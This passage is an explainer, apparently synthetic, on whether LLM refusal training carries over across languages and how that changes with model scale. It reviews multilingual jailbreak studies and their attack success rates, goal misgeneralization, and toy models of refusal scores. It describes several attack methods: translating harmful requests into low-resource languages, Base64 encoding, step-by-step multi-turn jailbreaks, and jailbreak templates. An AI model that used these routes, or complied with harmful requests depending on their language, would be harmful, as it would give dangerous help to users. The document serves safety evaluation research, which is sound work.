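# Cross-lingual transfer of fine-tuned behaviors and safety training, and how it depends on model scale

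## What it means for a trained behavior to carry over to another language

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text in many languages, then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Most of these examples are in English, although people use the model in many other languages. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a behavior trained in one language also appears in a language that these examples did not include. The language of the training examples is the source language, and the language of the test is the target language.

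Suppose a developer trains a model, using only English examples, to refuse requests for help forging a passport, and someone then asks for the same help in Latvian or Zulu. The training examples fit both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English", so they don't show which rule the model learned. The first real evidence is how the model responds to the Latvian or Zulu request.

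Tests of released models show that refusal rates can differ widely between languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) gave 1,400 harmful prompts per language to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model gave harmful answers to 0.60% of the English prompts and 34.55% of the Latvian ones. A copy altered to remove its refusals reached 53.89% in Latvian, so the intact model falls between full refusal and none in that language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report that the same model had a failure rate of 97% in Zulu, compared with an average of about 8% across English and four other widely used languages. Neither team controlled which languages Meta used in safety training, so these results show a gap between languages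 but not how much English training alone would carry over.

Both studies class their language as low-resource, which means that training corpora contain little text in it. The threshold varies between studies. Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish as low-resource, while Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, class it as high-resource. They classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and call a language low-resource only if its share is under 0.1%.

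### Two rules that fit the same examples

The problem with the English examples is a general one. Training selects a network's parameters by their score on the training data. If two settings of the parameters score equally well there but behave differently elsewhere, the score doesn't determine which one training produces. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that the result then depends on the network's inductive bias (its built-in lean toward some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. The paper uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where the model stays competent in a new situation but its behavior there serves a goal that nobody intended.

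One of their examples is a simple grid game in which an agent earns reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and then let it play for 200 steps. It kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had met stretches without monsters and did not make this mistake. English-only refusal data resemble the 25-step episodes because they lack the cases that would distinguish the two rules.

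Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, demonstrated the same thing between languages. They worked with two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, which label text and do not write it. They trained one copy on a task in the source language alone and another copy on the source and target languages together, and then blended the two sets of parameters:

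θ(α) = α · θ(both languages) + (1 − α) · θ(source only)

As α went from 0 to 1, performance in the source language stayed almost flat while performance in the target language climbed smoothly. A whole line of solutions can therefore perform about equally well in English but very differently in Hindi, and training on English data doesn't favor the solutions that work better in Hindi. The experiment tested skills such as parsing and recognizing names, so it proves that the problem exists but doesn't show how large it is for refusals in a current chat model.

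In the good case, called language-independent goal attachment, a trained goal attaches to the meaning of a situation regardless of language. Shah and colleagues define goals by behavior alone. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as accomplishing that goal, and the model needs no internal representation of the goal or desire for it. Under this definition, language-independent goal attachment means only that the model responds to the same request in the same way in every language it can handle. A stronger claim would be that the same internal mechanism produces the response each time. The weaker claim can be true without the stronger one, since a model could have separate refusal rules for English and Latvian that happen to agree.

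### How developers train a model to refuse

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict what comes next in text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and the languages in the corpus. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with the answers they want, and it learns to produce similar ones. In preference training, a person or another model marks which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers can use these judgments to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then adjust the language model toward answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative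 to the rejected one.

Refusal training applies these same methods to examples of refusals. The dataset that Krasnodębska and colleagues built has over 4,000 preference pairs in each of 12 European languages, and each pair gives a harmful question with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used both stages in turn. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, cut the share of harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B from 15.9% to 1.7% on the paper's multilingual test, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts worded like harmful ones from 4.5% to 14.1%. A round of DPO then lowered those refusals to 5.3% and left harmful replies at 2.0%. Because the training data were multilingual, these results illustrate what each stage does but don't test transfer from English.

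Multilingual safety datasets are unusual. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 datasets were only in English. Neuwinger and colleagues give practical reasons for this. Recruiting native speakers who are willing to write and judge harmful material is slow and expensive, and human testers seldom attack models at scale in smaller languages. Machine translation misses locally harmful content, such as regional slurs or extremist groups unknown abroad, and well-trained models tend to refuse to translate harmful prompts.

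### Measuring what carried over

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The rate depends on how the answers are judged. Krasnodębska and colleagues use two safety classifiers, with a third model to break ties. Ifebi and colleagues count every answer that their classifier does not label a refusal as a successful attack. Their 97% for Zulu is therefore not directly comparable with the 34.55% for Latvian.

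A low ASR can also be misleading. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had rated non-harmful, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while another 51.5% were language-related deflections or failures to produce a usable answer. A model can look safe in a language because it is bad at that language or because it refuses nearly everything. To detect the second problem, careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down.

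Language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the prompt, can reveal problems that attack success rate (ASR) does not measure. In tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss-20b had an ASR at or below 2%, but it almost always replied with the same English apology. That reply is safe, but it is a poor answer for a Latvian speaker who reads no English.

To compare languages or models, it helps to relate the change in the target language to the change in the source language. The transfer ratio does this with proportional changes. Write S₀ and S₁ for the source-language ASR before and after training, and T₀ and T₁ for the target-language ASR:

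transfer ratio = [(T₀ − T₁) / T₀] ÷ [(S₀ − S₁) / S₀]

In a hypothetical example, English-only training lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 4% in English and from 60% to 15% in the target language. The proportional falls are 76/80 = 0.95 and 45/60 = 0.75, so the transfer ratio is 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. A ratio of 1 would mean that the attack success rate fell by the same proportion in both languages, 0 that it did not change in the target language, and a negative value that it rose there.

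The ratio can be high even when a large safety gap remains. In this example it is 0.79, but speakers of the target language still get harmful answers nearly four times as often as English speakers. The result also depends on how the falls are measured, since dividing them in percentage points (45 by 76) would have given 0.59. The ratio is unstable when starting values are low. With 100 prompts and a starting ASR of 4%, a single answer changes the proportional fall by 0.25. The formula also requires a measurement from before training, which testers of a finished commercial model seldom have. Krasnodębska and colleagues obtained one by starting their own training from model copies with the refusals removed.

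### Three ways a refusal can fail

At least three different faults can lead a model to answer a harmful request in Zulu, and the reply alone is not enough to tell which one caused it.

The model may not understand the request. Comprehension drops steeply in some models outside English. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the four smaller models recovered the goal of a request 99.2% of the time in English and between 10.0% and 48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages. This is a failure of capability and is not evidence about which refusal rule the model learned, since even a perfectly general rule can't be applied to a request the model doesn't understand.

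A model may also understand a request but fail to recognize that it is harmful. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that answers a general-knowledge question correctly in a language and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. One such pair is weak evidence, since the harmful request may have been harder to understand, but it makes ignorance of the language less plausible as an explanation for every failure.

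The remaining possibility is that the model registers the harm and complies anyway. Here, "registers" means that researchers can tell from the model's internal activity whether a prompt is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports treating this as a separate fault. In the chat models it studied, activity at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while activity a few positions later clustered by whether the model refused.

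Aziz and colleagues tested three models for this fault in 23 languages. The refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, while the models still answered most harmless prompts. A measure of harmfulness derived only from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource ones, far better than chance even in the weakest cases. But harmful prompts scored lower in those languages, and fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. This makes it harder to distinguish failing to recognize harm from recognizing it but not refusing. A model could apply the same rule in every language, "refuse when the harm signal is strong enough", and still fail to refuse in Amharic because the signal is too weak there.

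Researchers can also claim this third fault too quickly. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) argue that models encode harmful concepts in four African languages, but that these representations do not trigger refusal. Part of their evidence is that literal translations and locally reworded versions of the same prompts produce nearly identical internal patterns. This similarity shows only that the models process the two wordings alike, not that they represent either one as harmful.

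The three faults have different implications for goal attachment. Only the last, when it occurs without the other two, would show that a refusal rule is tied to a language. In that case, the model reads the request and the harm shows up in its internal activity as clearly as in English, but it still does not refuse.

### What a fair test of scale needs

Many researchers expect behaviors to transfer more across languages in larger models, on the theory that larger models represent the same meaning more similarly across languages. A test of this should compare models of several sizes from one family, all pretrained on the same languages and fine-tuned on the same data with the same method. It should also include several training runs at each size.

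*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) compares two sizes of the BLOOM model, but the comparison can't show whether size affects transfer because the two models also differed in how many parameters were updated. The researchers trained both with DPO on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text and measured toxicity in 17 languages. The probability of toxic output fell from 45.6% to 6.3% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 49.2% to 14.5% in the one with 7.1 billion. However, they updated all the parameters of the smaller model and trained the larger one through adapters, small add-on modules that amount to less than 2% of the trainable parameters. They think this very likely explains why toxicity fell less in the larger model.

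Krasnodębska and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of model size, using the same data and method on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. However, they tested only two sizes, and the starting copies differed in more than size. Before any of the new training, the stripped 70B copy nearly always answered in the language of the prompt, while the stripped 8B copy did so for only 73.79% of Slovak prompts.

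Repeated runs matter more for transfer than for most questions in machine learning. Wu and colleagues found that changing the random seed affected results in the target language considerably, but had very little effect in the source language. With only one run per model size, a difference between a small and a large model may be due to chance. Li and colleagues sensibly averaged five runs for one of their small models.

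Even a test that met all these conditions could not distinguish a more general refusal rule from better comprehension. Larger models usually understand low-resource languages better, so if a 70B model refuses more often in Zulu than an 8B model does, it may have understood more of the requests. Separating the two explanations requires a comprehension test in each target language at each model size, alongside the ASR.

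## Why larger models might transfer more, and why they might not

The expectation that larger models transfer more depends on whether they represent the same request more similarly across languages. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations. If a harmful request in English and its Zulu translation produce similar activations, training that changes the response to one will probably change the response to the other.

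In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give a general reason why larger models might transfer more. They argue that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world, because images and text are both traces of the same reality. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Language models that predicted text better also grouped image captions more like vision models grouped the images.

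"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three explanations for why larger models might form more similar representations. First, a larger network can compute more functions, so two large networks are more likely than two small ones to both be able to learn the same best representation. Second, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Third, networks are biased toward simple solutions. These explanations extend naturally to languages, since English and Zulu texts describe the same world, and one shared representation of forgery is simpler than a separate one for each of a hundred languages.

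The extension is still a guess, because Huh and colleagues compare separate models, while transfer concerns two languages inside one model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that activations depend on the data as well as on the model, so capacity alone is unlikely to explain why they align. For example, giving a model ten times the parameters does not add to the small amount of Zulu text it learns from.

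Languages do share some representations inside at least one model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) examines how LLaMA3-8B processed 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. Activations for the different languages were separate in the first layers, converged in the middle layers and separated again at the end, to a degree that varied between languages. A study of one model can't show whether size matters, but this one makes transfer through shared representations plausible.

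### A toy model of transfer

A toy model can illustrate how similar activations would affect refusal, though it leaves out most of what happens in a real network.

Let h be the activations for a prompt and w a list of weights of the same length. The refusal score is w · h, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The model refuses when the score passes a threshold. The training data are pairs of similarly worded English prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Let d_en be the average activations for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones.

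Training should widen the gap between the scores of the two groups. The average gap is w · d_en, and the direction that widens it fastest is d_en itself, so a training step changes the weights by

Δw = η · d_en

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Now let d_x be the same difference between harmful and harmless prompts in language x. The step widens the gap by η · (d_en · d_x) in that language and by η · |d_en|² in English. Dividing the first by the second gives

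effect in x relative to English = (d_en · d_x) / |d_en|² = cosine(d_en, d_x) × |d_x| / |d_en|

The cosine is 1 when the two differences point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The other factor compares their lengths, which measure how strongly harm shows up in the activations of each language. With a cosine of 0.9 and a relative length of 0.8, the effect in language x is 0.72 of the effect in English. With a cosine of 0.5 and a relative length of 0.6, it is 0.30. If larger models represent harm more similarly across languages, a language should move from the second case toward the first as models grow.

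These figures describe scores, and the refusal threshold can turn a moderate difference in scores into a large difference in behavior. Suppose training raises the score of a typical harmful English prompt from 0 to 10, and the model refuses above 5. The matching prompt scores 7.2 in the first case, so the model refuses it, but only 3.0 in the second, so the model answers. Refusals in a language could therefore appear suddenly as models grow, even if the activations converge gradually.

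The result also depends on the harmless half of each pair. Suppose the activations for a prompt are a sum of parts: m if the request is harmful, plus e if it is in English or z if it is in the target language. Each part has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Both languages share m, so in this example they represent harm identically. With matched pairs, e cancels in the subtraction and the weights move along m alone. With harmful English prompts only, nothing cancels, and the weights move along m + e. A third possible mixture combines harmful prompts in English with harmless prompts split evenly between the two languages, and then the weights move along m + e/2 − z/2. The scores after one step (with η = 1 and weights that start at 0) are:

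| Prompt | Matched English pairs | Harmful English only | Harmful English, harmless in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Harmful, target language | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, English | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, target language | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last two columns, a harmful request in the target language gets the same score as a harmless one in English, so no threshold would make the model refuse the first and answer the second. Refusal can therefore fail to transfer even when the two languages share the representation of harm perfectly, because the training data made English itself a reason to refuse. The third mixture is the worrying one in practice, since a developer could easily create it by combining English safety data with multilingual chat data.

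*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in models of about 2 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple facts about births and deaths in two artificial languages. The models recalled over 99% of the facts in the language that had stated them, but between 40% and 100% in the other. Facts transferred only when a model came to represent both languages alike early in training. This was less likely when the language of a sentence was easy to recognize and also helped to predict the answer, for instance because one language mentioned certain cities more often. Evening out these frequencies improved recall across languages, even with no facts stated in both. In a multilingual mixture whose harmful prompts are all in English, the language is likewise easy to recognize and predicts refusal. But these models learned facts from scratch, whereas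 fine-tuning starts from a model that already has representations.

The toy model also holds the activations fixed, while real fine-tuning usually changes them, which can greatly reduce the benefit of better cross-lingual alignment. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained a 270-million-parameter version of XLM-R to represent translated sentences more alike, then taught it to classify sentences in English and tested it in nine other languages. When the English stage trained only the final layer, as in the toy model, the extra alignment raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. When that stage trained every parameter, the extra alignment changed accuracy by at most one point from a baseline of 88%.

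Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, also found that alignment matters when the parameters stay fixed. They gave six models, each with up to 4 billion parameters, four worked examples in one language and a task in another. The similarity of a model's activations for the two languages predicted success much better than the languages' linguistic similarity did. Both results support the toy model where its main assumption holds, but the toy model is least reliable for full fine-tuning. Neither study measured d_en and d_x for harm, and two languages could have similar activations overall but differ in that respect.

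### When ability outruns safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that scale can widen the gap between a model's abilities and its safety training. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities in areas that safety training didn't cover. They use the term "mismatched generalization" for the resulting failure, in which a model can handle a new kind of input but doesn't refuse harmful requests in that form.

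Their clearest example is Base64, a way of encoding ordinary text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. They put 32 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and it gave harmful answers to 3% of them in both plain English and Base64. It refused the other 97% in plain English but only 6% in Base64, where the remaining 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor relevant answers because it mostly couldn't read the encoding. The more capable GPT-4 could read Base64 and followed encoded instructions with fewer safeguards than it applied to plain ones, a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo was too limited to have.

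Wei and colleagues include translation in their list of disguises and urge caution about claims that safety training generalizes across languages. Base64 is an extreme case, though. Human languages have grammar and describe the same world, so a model is more likely to process Zulu like English than to process Base64 that way. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differed in more than size, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often. The comparison shows that greater ability can create a new vulnerability even as the model becomes safer on ordinary requests.

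Whether the convergence argument holds for refusals depends on what refusal training changes. If it acts on activations that all languages share, a model that gets better at Zulu will also get better at refusing in Zulu. If it acts on features of English, the model can help with crimes in each new language it learns.

### Why harmful answers might peak at a middle size

Both arguments could be right at different sizes. Let u be the share of harmful requests in the target language that a model understands well enough to answer, and r the share of those that it refuses. If a request that the model does not understand never produces a harmful answer, then

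ASR = u × (1 − r)

This rises whenever u grows by a larger factor than (1 − r) shrinks. The hypothetical models below show how that could produce a peak. The last column counts every reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, assuming that a model never refuses a request it doesn't understand.

| Model | Understands (u) | Refuses what it understands (r) | Harmful answers | All non-refusals |
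|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 10% | 9% | 99% |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 49% | 79% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 14.5% |

The small model fails to understand the request, the medium one understands and complies, and the large one understands and refuses. The small and large models therefore have almost the same attack success rate, but for different reasons. A study of only two sizes could find that the rate rises, falls or stays the same with scale, depending on which two it compared.

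The scoring rule matters just as much. Under the rule used in the last column, the peak disappears and safety seems to improve steadily with size. Ifebi and colleagues use the same rule, so their failure rates would not show such a peak.

The Base64 results illustrate the first two stages. The third is a conjecture, and Wei and colleagues doubt that scale alone would produce it. It could also appear without transfer if the large model's developer added refusals in the target language to the training data.

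By the same arithmetic, if r were 90% in all three models, better comprehension alone would raise refusals from 9% to 85.5% of all harmful requests.

### A separate rule for each language

Extra capacity might also reduce sharing between languages. A small network has limited capacity, and using the same parameters for two languages is one way to save it. A large network has enough capacity to process each language separately.

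Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested this idea on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained it on a simplified New Testament in English and in "Fake-English", an exact copy in which every word piece had a new code, so the two languages shared no vocabulary. They scored how well the model's activations matched words and sentences with their counterparts. The score was 0.70 for a small network and 0.58 for a network twelve times as wide. When each language also had its own codes for word positions, the small network scored 0.30 and the large one 0.01, although the large one still predicted text about as well.

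Even here, the larger network in the basic comparison got worse at matching words but no worse at matching sentences. It was also trained on only 228,000 words, very few for its size, whereas developers of current models increase data along with parameters. Still, newer models provide some support for the idea. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) found that larger Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models moved away from the shared space toward language-specific ones, although this hurt transfer less at large sizes.

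If refusal worked this way, English training would teach a large model to refuse in English and leave its behavior in Zulu roughly as it was after pretraining. This would be one mechanism behind mismatched generalization, and it specifically predicts that adding Zulu refusals to the training data would fix refusal in Zulu but do little for any other language.

### Incompetence and wrongly learned goals

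A small model that can't help a forger in Zulu and a large model that helps when it shouldn't both fail to do what their developers intended, but research on goal misgeneralization treats these as different kinds of failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. The agent had kept its skills but learned the wrong goal, whereas dying on the way or getting stuck would have been a failure of capability.

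Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a substitute goal when that goal is easier to learn than the intended one and coincides with it during training. In another of their games, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of the cases counted. Their training had left open whether color or shape mattered, much as refusal training in English leaves open whether language matters.

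In the coin game, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Similarly, training a language model on a few refusals in other languages might help it refuse across languages, provided that it doesn't learn a separate rule for each one.

The distinction is harder to draw in a language model than in a game. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning or a better prompt quickly gets it to perform well. By this test, a model that refuses reliably in Zulu after a handful of Zulu examples already had the necessary ability. If it complied with harmful Zulu requests before then, its behavior fitted a different goal, such as "be helpful unless a harmful request is in English". A model that needs thousands of examples is probably still learning to understand the requests. The test has no sharp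 boundary, so a model that understands Zulu but detects harm only weakly could be classified either way.

One of their examples shows how uncertain such a diagnosis can be. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give informative answers whether or not they were harmful. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so the model may have learned what they rewarded. Similarly, a refusal gap in Zulu is evidence of a misgeneralized goal only if the training data didn't reward compliance in Zulu.

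Greater competence doesn't correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that an agent planning toward the wrong goal may do more damage when it understands its environment better. In the hypothetical example, the rise from the small to the medium model reflects a shift from failures of competence to failures that look like a wrongly learned goal. Shah and colleagues note that scale often makes models more robust, but they leave its effect on goal misgeneralization to future work.

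### What each hypothesis predicts

The predictions below assume refusal training in English only, and models that understand the target language better as they grow.

| Hypothesis | Refusal of harmful requests the model understands, as size grows | Attack success rate in the target language | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models share more of their representation of harm | Rises toward the English level | Falls once comprehension is good | The difference between harmful and harmless prompts becomes more alike across languages |
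| The rule is general at every size, and comprehension limits it | Stays high | Stays low, with a slight rise | Total refusals rise in step with comprehension scores |
| Ability outruns safety training | Stays well below the English level | Rises | Harmful answers become more accurate and usable |
| Comprehension improves first and refusal catches up | Starts low, then rises steeply | Rises, then falls | Three or more sizes show a peak in the middle |
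| Larger models learn a separate rule for each language | Stays low or falls | Rises | Refusals added in one new language help only that language |

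## Safety tests of released models in low-resource languages

Tests of released models measure the safety gap that users encounter between languages, but they do not show what causes it. Since 2023, the gap has become small or reversed in some commercial models, but it remains large in several open ones.

### The first tests, in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful English requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and used Google Translate to put them into 12 other languages. They sent the requests to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies, such as nonsense. The table gives their results for six languages. Its last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the unclear replies.

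| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% | 76% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% | 47% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% | 86% |

GPT-4 had a lower attack success rate (ASR) in Hmong than in Zulu, but it refused less than 5% of the Hmong requests. Most of its other Hmong replies were unusable, often because it only identified the language or translated the request. A later model that was better at Hmong and equally likely to refuse could therefore give more harmful answers. The 86% can't be used to predict how many, because the requests that GPT-4 answered clearly may have been unusual.

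The paper's best-known figure is a 79% success rate for low-resource languages. A request counted as successful if it worked in at least one of four languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani), so the figure applies to an attacker who can try all four. The average success rate for each of these languages alone was 35%, compared with 8% for the four mid-resource languages and 3% for the four high-resource languages other than English.

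In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the MultiJail dataset from 315 English prompts and native speakers' translations of them into nine languages. They call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Google Translate translated the models' answers into English, and GPT-4 then labeled them. In a pilot test, GPT-4's labels agreed well with those of human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

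| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

Bengali accounts for most of ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages. The model gave harmful answers to 28.25% of the Bengali prompts, which means the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged only about 8%. That is below the medium-resource average, so the amount of text in a language doesn't reliably predict how safe a model is in it.

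Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali and found similar ASRs, 13.3% and 12.7%, although they used different prompts and translated them in different ways. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues class it as low-resource.

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models in ten widely spoken languages. Its benchmark, XSafety, has 2,800 prompts per language, most of them translated from a Chinese dataset and proofread by professional translators. On average, 8.0% of the models' answers were unsafe in English and 22.9% in the other languages, with a high of 47.0% in Bengali. The gap varied greatly between models. Between English and Bengali, the rate rose from 10.3% to 21.9% for Google's PaLM-2 and from 6.0% to 81.6% for Vicuna, an open model.

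ChatGPT judged the XSafety answers, again in English translation, and human checkers agreed with 88.5% of its labels in a sample. An error rate of over 11% doesn't cast much doubt on the result for Vicuna in Bengali, but it makes a figure as low as ChatGPT's own 1.0% in English hard to interpret.

### Newer models

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested newer models on AdvBench in ten languages. The attack success rate (ASR) for OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed below 1% in every language. In Bengali it was 0.77%, compared with 13.27% for the 2023 version of GPT-4. The highest ASR for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.54%, in Swahili. The two studies used different judges, and developers may have trained on AdvBench in the meantime, so general safety may have improved less than the drop in ASR would imply.

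HarmBench, a set of 200 requests that the models found harder to handle safely, shows a clear difference between the commercial models and the open Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba:

| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

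The larger Qwen model was safer in English, Bengali and Telugu but much less safe in Swahili. This fits the conjecture that comprehension improves before refusal does, but the evidence is weak. Atil and colleagues don't count invalid answers as unsafe or say how many Swahili answers were invalid, and they had no Swahili speaker to check the judge. The rise in unsafe Swahili answers was also smaller on AdvBench, from 36.15% to 44.81%. Across all languages and prompt types, the two Qwen sizes did not differ significantly, whereas Llama 3.1 70B was somewhat safer than the 8B version.

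Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, can reveal differences between languages that plain requests do not. Atil and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test with two published types of jailbreak. One of them raised GPT-4o's attack success rate (ASR) from 0.77% to 92.50% in Bengali, but only from 0.19% to 10.96% in English.

Low-resource languages were sometimes safer than English. With the other type of jailbreak, which disguises requests as logical formulas, English went from the safest language on average to the least safe, and Telugu became the safest. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow complicated instructions better in high-resource languages, including the instructions in an attack. A jailbreak test therefore measures language ability as well as safety.

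### Four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, each of which makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl. They first sent single requests, using the 47 MultiJail prompts that Google Translate had handled best. Only DeepSeek-V3 had an attack success rate above 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the effect of language on harmful answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With 47 prompts, a single answer changes the rate by about two percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small difference between languages.

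Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer gets past the safeguards, and they contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili in 2023. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the MultiJail averages for plain requests imply that the Swahili rate was 16.5% or lower. The 83.49% figure is much closer to the 80.92% of non-English prompts that ChatGPT answered harmfully after Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak instruction.

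Harmful answers were far more common in longer conversations that approached a forbidden goal step by step. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model, translated them automatically and sent the messages to all seven models. They then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves with three of the models.

| Language | Automated | Human testers | Change (percentage points) |
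|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Overall, they report an increase from 59.8% in automated tests to 75.8% in human tests, and attribute the lower automated figure to poor translation. This is hard to accept because the English rate rose by 15.3 points, more than in Swahili, Zulu or Xhosa, even though English needed no translation. Much of the increase may be because the human testers could adapt to the model's replies, which the automated script couldn't do. Weighting may also account for part of it, since an equal average of the five human figures is 72.1%.

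Other evidence also suggests that translation mattered. The automated conversations in Zulu and Xhosa produced more unrelated and garbled answers, and success rates were strongly correlated with translation quality (between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the measure). But Google Translate did worst in the languages with the least text on the web, and the models are probably weakest in those languages too. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether poor translation was responsible or the models would have done badly even with good translations.

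### Splitting a safety failure into factors

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the influences that an attack success rate combines. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In their version, the models are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

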